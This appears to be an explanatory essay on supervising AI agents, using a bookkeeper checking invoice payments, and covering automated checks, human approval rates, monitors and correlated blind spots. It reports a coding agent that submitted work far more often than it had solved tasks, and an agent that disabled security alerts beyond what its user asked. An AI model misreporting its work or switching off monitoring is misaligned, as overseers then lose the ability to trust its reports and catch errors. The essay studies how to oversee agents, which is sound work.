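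Reversible actions make mistakes less harmful, which lowers *L* in the checking rule. Simon's example of correcting errors instead of predicting them is a city that fails to forecast a blizzard but still has snowplows. Similarly, a three-day delay before payment allows a mistake to be corrected if somebody notices it within three days, but it doesn't help with an error that first appears in the supplier's monthly statement.

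Modules help only if something other than the agent confirms each module's result. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs of coding agents. One model submitted work in all of its runs, but an external test showed that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of them. The result "supplier confirmed" is much more useful if a program has compared the account number with the firm's records than if the agent simply reported it.

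Automated checks and sampling work best together. Suppose a program compares each draft with the purchase order, the delivery record and earlier payments. It clears 48 of the day's 60 invoices and sends the bookkeeper the other 12 with the mismatches marked. She spends five minutes on each of the 12 and on three random invoices from the 48. This takes her an hour and a quarter, while checking all 60 would take five hours.

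Whether this catches more errors depends on her stamina. Suppose the 12 doubtful invoices contain 70 percent of the agent's errors, and she finds 80 percent of the errors in whatever she checks. She then catches 56 percent of all errors among the doubtful invoices and another 1.5 percent in her sample, for a total of 57.5 percent. Checking everything for five hours would catch more unless fatigue lowered her overall rate below 57.5 percent. Either way, the new arrangement takes a quarter of the time.

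Claude Code's automated check combines several of these designs. According to Anthropic, it is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. It should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. When a command could discard unsaved work, the check receives information on whether any exists. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

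### What people add to an automated check

In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 937 dangerous commands and the testers refused 143. A firm that already has such a check needs to know how many more commands a person would stop. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone, and let the other 110 through.

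People helped less than their own catch rate would suggest. They refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2 percent of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 13.6 percent of those 116, or 16 commands. The commands that got past the check therefore also tended to be harder for people. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if every tester saw a different command. It would be weaker evidence if the study reused a few commands, because one that was hard to recognise could then account for many of the 116.

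The extra protection also takes a lot of human time. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a person takes five seconds to answer each prompt. At the study's rates, people would spend more than 240 hours answering about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check had missed.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the person or the check has the final say. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check blocked. If people could release any blocked command they thought safe, and they behaved as the testers did, only 137 commands would stay blocked and the catch rate would fall from 89 percent to 13 percent. People would surely look harder at a command marked as blocked, so the real drop should be smaller, but letting them release commands could still weaken the firm's protection. Letting the bookkeeper stop payments that the check has cleared carries no such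 risk. The firm could require her to record evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, when she releases a payment that the check has blocked.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages are a poor measure of how common such harm is overall.

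People may still be useful for judging plans or goals. The study tested single commands that were dangerous in themselves, which a check can often recognise from the command and its context. Booking the pump as a repair destroys nothing, and an accountant can reverse it, so a check designed to prevent irreversible damage would let it through. It is even harder to tell from the command whether the firm should be buying a pump at all.

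People may also have information that the check lacks. For example, the owner may have told the bookkeeper on the phone that he had sent the pump back. The testers had no such information because they were not working on their own projects. Users reject plans more readily than single actions, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that their objections are right. A direct test would plant faulty plans among sound ones and compare how well experts and an automated check find them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on.

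### Supervising the checker

Somebody has to supervise the automated check too, and if people can't keep up with the agent, it is unclear how they will supervise both.

Part of the answer is that a duplicate check only has to detect whether a payment repeats an earlier one, while an invoice agent has to do forty things well. The firm can test the check by running it on hundreds of old invoices overnight, which it could never ask the bookkeeper to do, and can repeat the test after every update.

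The test needs to include enough errors. Jarmak gives an example with 950 routine invoices, 30 borderline ones and 20 defective ones. A sample of 100 in these proportions contains two defective invoices, so one miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Testing 40 invoices of each kind gives a much steadier figure. The tester then has to weight the results back to the real proportions, because a check that does well on 40 borderline invoices may still raise too many false alarms on 950 routine ones.

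AI developers test their own safeguards in a related way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. OpenAI therefore uses other AI agents as auditors, which vary tasks and surroundings to draw out bad behaviour. The company then examines whether its safeguards would detect and contain that behaviour. OpenAI also says that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

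The agent must also be unable to turn off the check. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. Nothing suggests malice, but a monitor that depends on those alerts fails when somebody needs it. For the same reason, the bookkeeper's firm should not give the agent permission to change the settings of its duplicate check.

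The most capable models are difficult to monitor as well as to test. AISI notes that many monitoring techniques are new, and that researchers do not yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail. Most monitors examine what a model writes and does. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this evidence may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and presents monitors that inspect a model's internal activity as an increasingly urgent addition.

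This activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, that the model computes between reading words and producing them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method for turning activations into readable text. Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A firm that buys an invoice agent cannot install such a monitor itself, so it has to rely on the vendor's word or its own checks of the payments.

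### When worker and checker share a blind spot

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors and an automated check misses 110 of them. A second check with the same miss rate would leave about 12 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But suppose 100 of the 110 missed errors come from an out-of-date tax rule that both checks have learned. The second check will miss those 100 as well, and so will a third that has learned the same rule.

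Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verification depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI produces false confidence when worker and checker have "correlated blind spots".

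They sort work by how much it costs to automate and how much it costs to verify. Reading the total on an invoice is cheap to automate and cheap to verify, so it belongs in the "safe industrial zone." An unusual tax treatment that no one but an auditor would question, two years later, may be just as cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They call this the "runaway risk zone" because a firm can gain from using unchecked output while other people bear some of the risk.

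The argument is a theoretical model and does not measure how often real checkers share errors with the systems they check. Its claim about costs also depends on how people verify. Displaying earlier payments side by side makes a duplicate much easier to recognise, even though the checker thinks no faster. Catalini and colleagues allow for this, since they want firms to invest in tools that make agents' work easier to observe. Their warning is strongest where no such tool exists and the only available checker learned from much the same material as the agent.

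Agreement between checkers is a poor test of independence. Jarmak points out that two graders who approve everything agree 100 percent of the time. In another of her examples, two graders each approve 90 of 100 items and agree on 90, but they would agree on 82 by chance alone.

The firm can do more by giving the checker different evidence. A program that compares the account number on the original invoice with the one in the firm's records doesn't depend on a language model's assumptions about tax or suppliers. But it would repeat the agent's mistakes if it used the number the agent had copied into the draft. Jarmak recommends using the simplest mechanism that can detect each kind of error, which here is an exact comparison of two numbers.

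This is in tension with Simon's advice for organisations. He saw good reasons for departments to work from common assumptions, even uncertain ones. If the production and marketing departments use different sales forecasts, the company will make the wrong number of goods. Agents that hand work to each other benefit from a common price list in the same way. But if the list is out of date, a checker that uses it will approve every payment at last year's price, so at least one check has to use the contract itself.

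### Fewer checks, less practice

Supervisors also lose practice when routine checks are removed, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Catalini and colleagues call the effect on beginners the *missing junior loop*. Firms that automate entry-level work stop producing the experts who would later verify difficult work. They also describe a *codifier's curse*, in which experts who write down what they know help train the systems that replace them. When the bookkeeper turns her knowledge of suppliers into rules for the automated check, the firm keeps the knowledge, but her successor may never learn why the rules exist.

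The loss may be smaller than it appears, because a person gets little accounting practice from clicking "approve" on 60 correct drafts. The redesigned day also saves her three and three-quarter hours, and she could work through six archived invoices without the agent in half an hour of that time. Catalini and colleagues also propose simulated practice, which they think could help people master a skill faster. However, the firm has to set aside time for this practice, and it probably bought the agent to save time.

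A filter also changes what she learns. If she sees only the 12 doubtful invoices a day, she may come to think the agent is much worse than it is, and she will lose her sense of what an ordinary invoice looks like. The three random invoices partly correct this, and they are also her only regular evidence about errors that the automated check misses.

### Which tasks suit redesign and which suit learning

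Redesign works best when someone can define a correct result in advance and check it against a reliable record. Learning support is more useful when the right answer depends on circumstances nobody has written down, or when a case is too unusual to justify building a check.

| Task | Better starting point | What it needs from the other approach |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing bank details | Redesign: an exact automated comparison | A bookkeeper who phones the supplier on a known number when they differ |
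| Finding duplicate payments | Redesign: an automated search or side-by-side records | Practice on duplicates with different invoice numbers |
| Accounting for an unusual purchase | Learning: examples with feedback | A filter that brings such purchases to her with the contract attached |
| Changing the agent's instructions | Learning: one change at a time, tested on old invoices | A test mode and a way to restore the old instructions |
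| Judging the agent's plan or goal | Learning: knowledge of the firm and its suppliers | A readable plan before the work begins |
| Staying alert all afternoon | Redesign: fewer requests | The habit of taking a break when she starts approving without looking |

Changing the system can also cost less per firm than training the supervisor. Suppose a vendor spends $20,000 on a duplicate check for 1,000 firms, or $20 for each. A one-day course for one bookkeeper costs her firm $288 in wages, at $6 for ten minutes, and she may need another after the next major update. But a flaw in the vendor's check affects all 1,000 firms at once, whereas 1,000 bookkeepers are unlikely to overlook the same payment on the same day.

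A small firm can rarely redesign its agent thoroughly. The bookkeeper may be able to lower an approval limit or remove a permission, but only the vendor can rebuild the approval prompt or add a three-day delay. If the vendor won't, training is her only remaining option, even for tasks that a simple program would do better.

Redesigning the system still requires people who know how the agent fails. Someone has to decide that a new bank account is suspicious and a new delivery address is not, a distinction people learn by handling invoices. A good filter also leaves the supervisor with the hard cases, as Bainbridge warned, because the 12 invoices that reach her are the ones a program could not settle.

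The usefulness of training depends just as much on the design of the system. A bookkeeper who has learned to recognise a fraudulent change of bank details can use that skill only if the change appears on her screen before the payment goes out.
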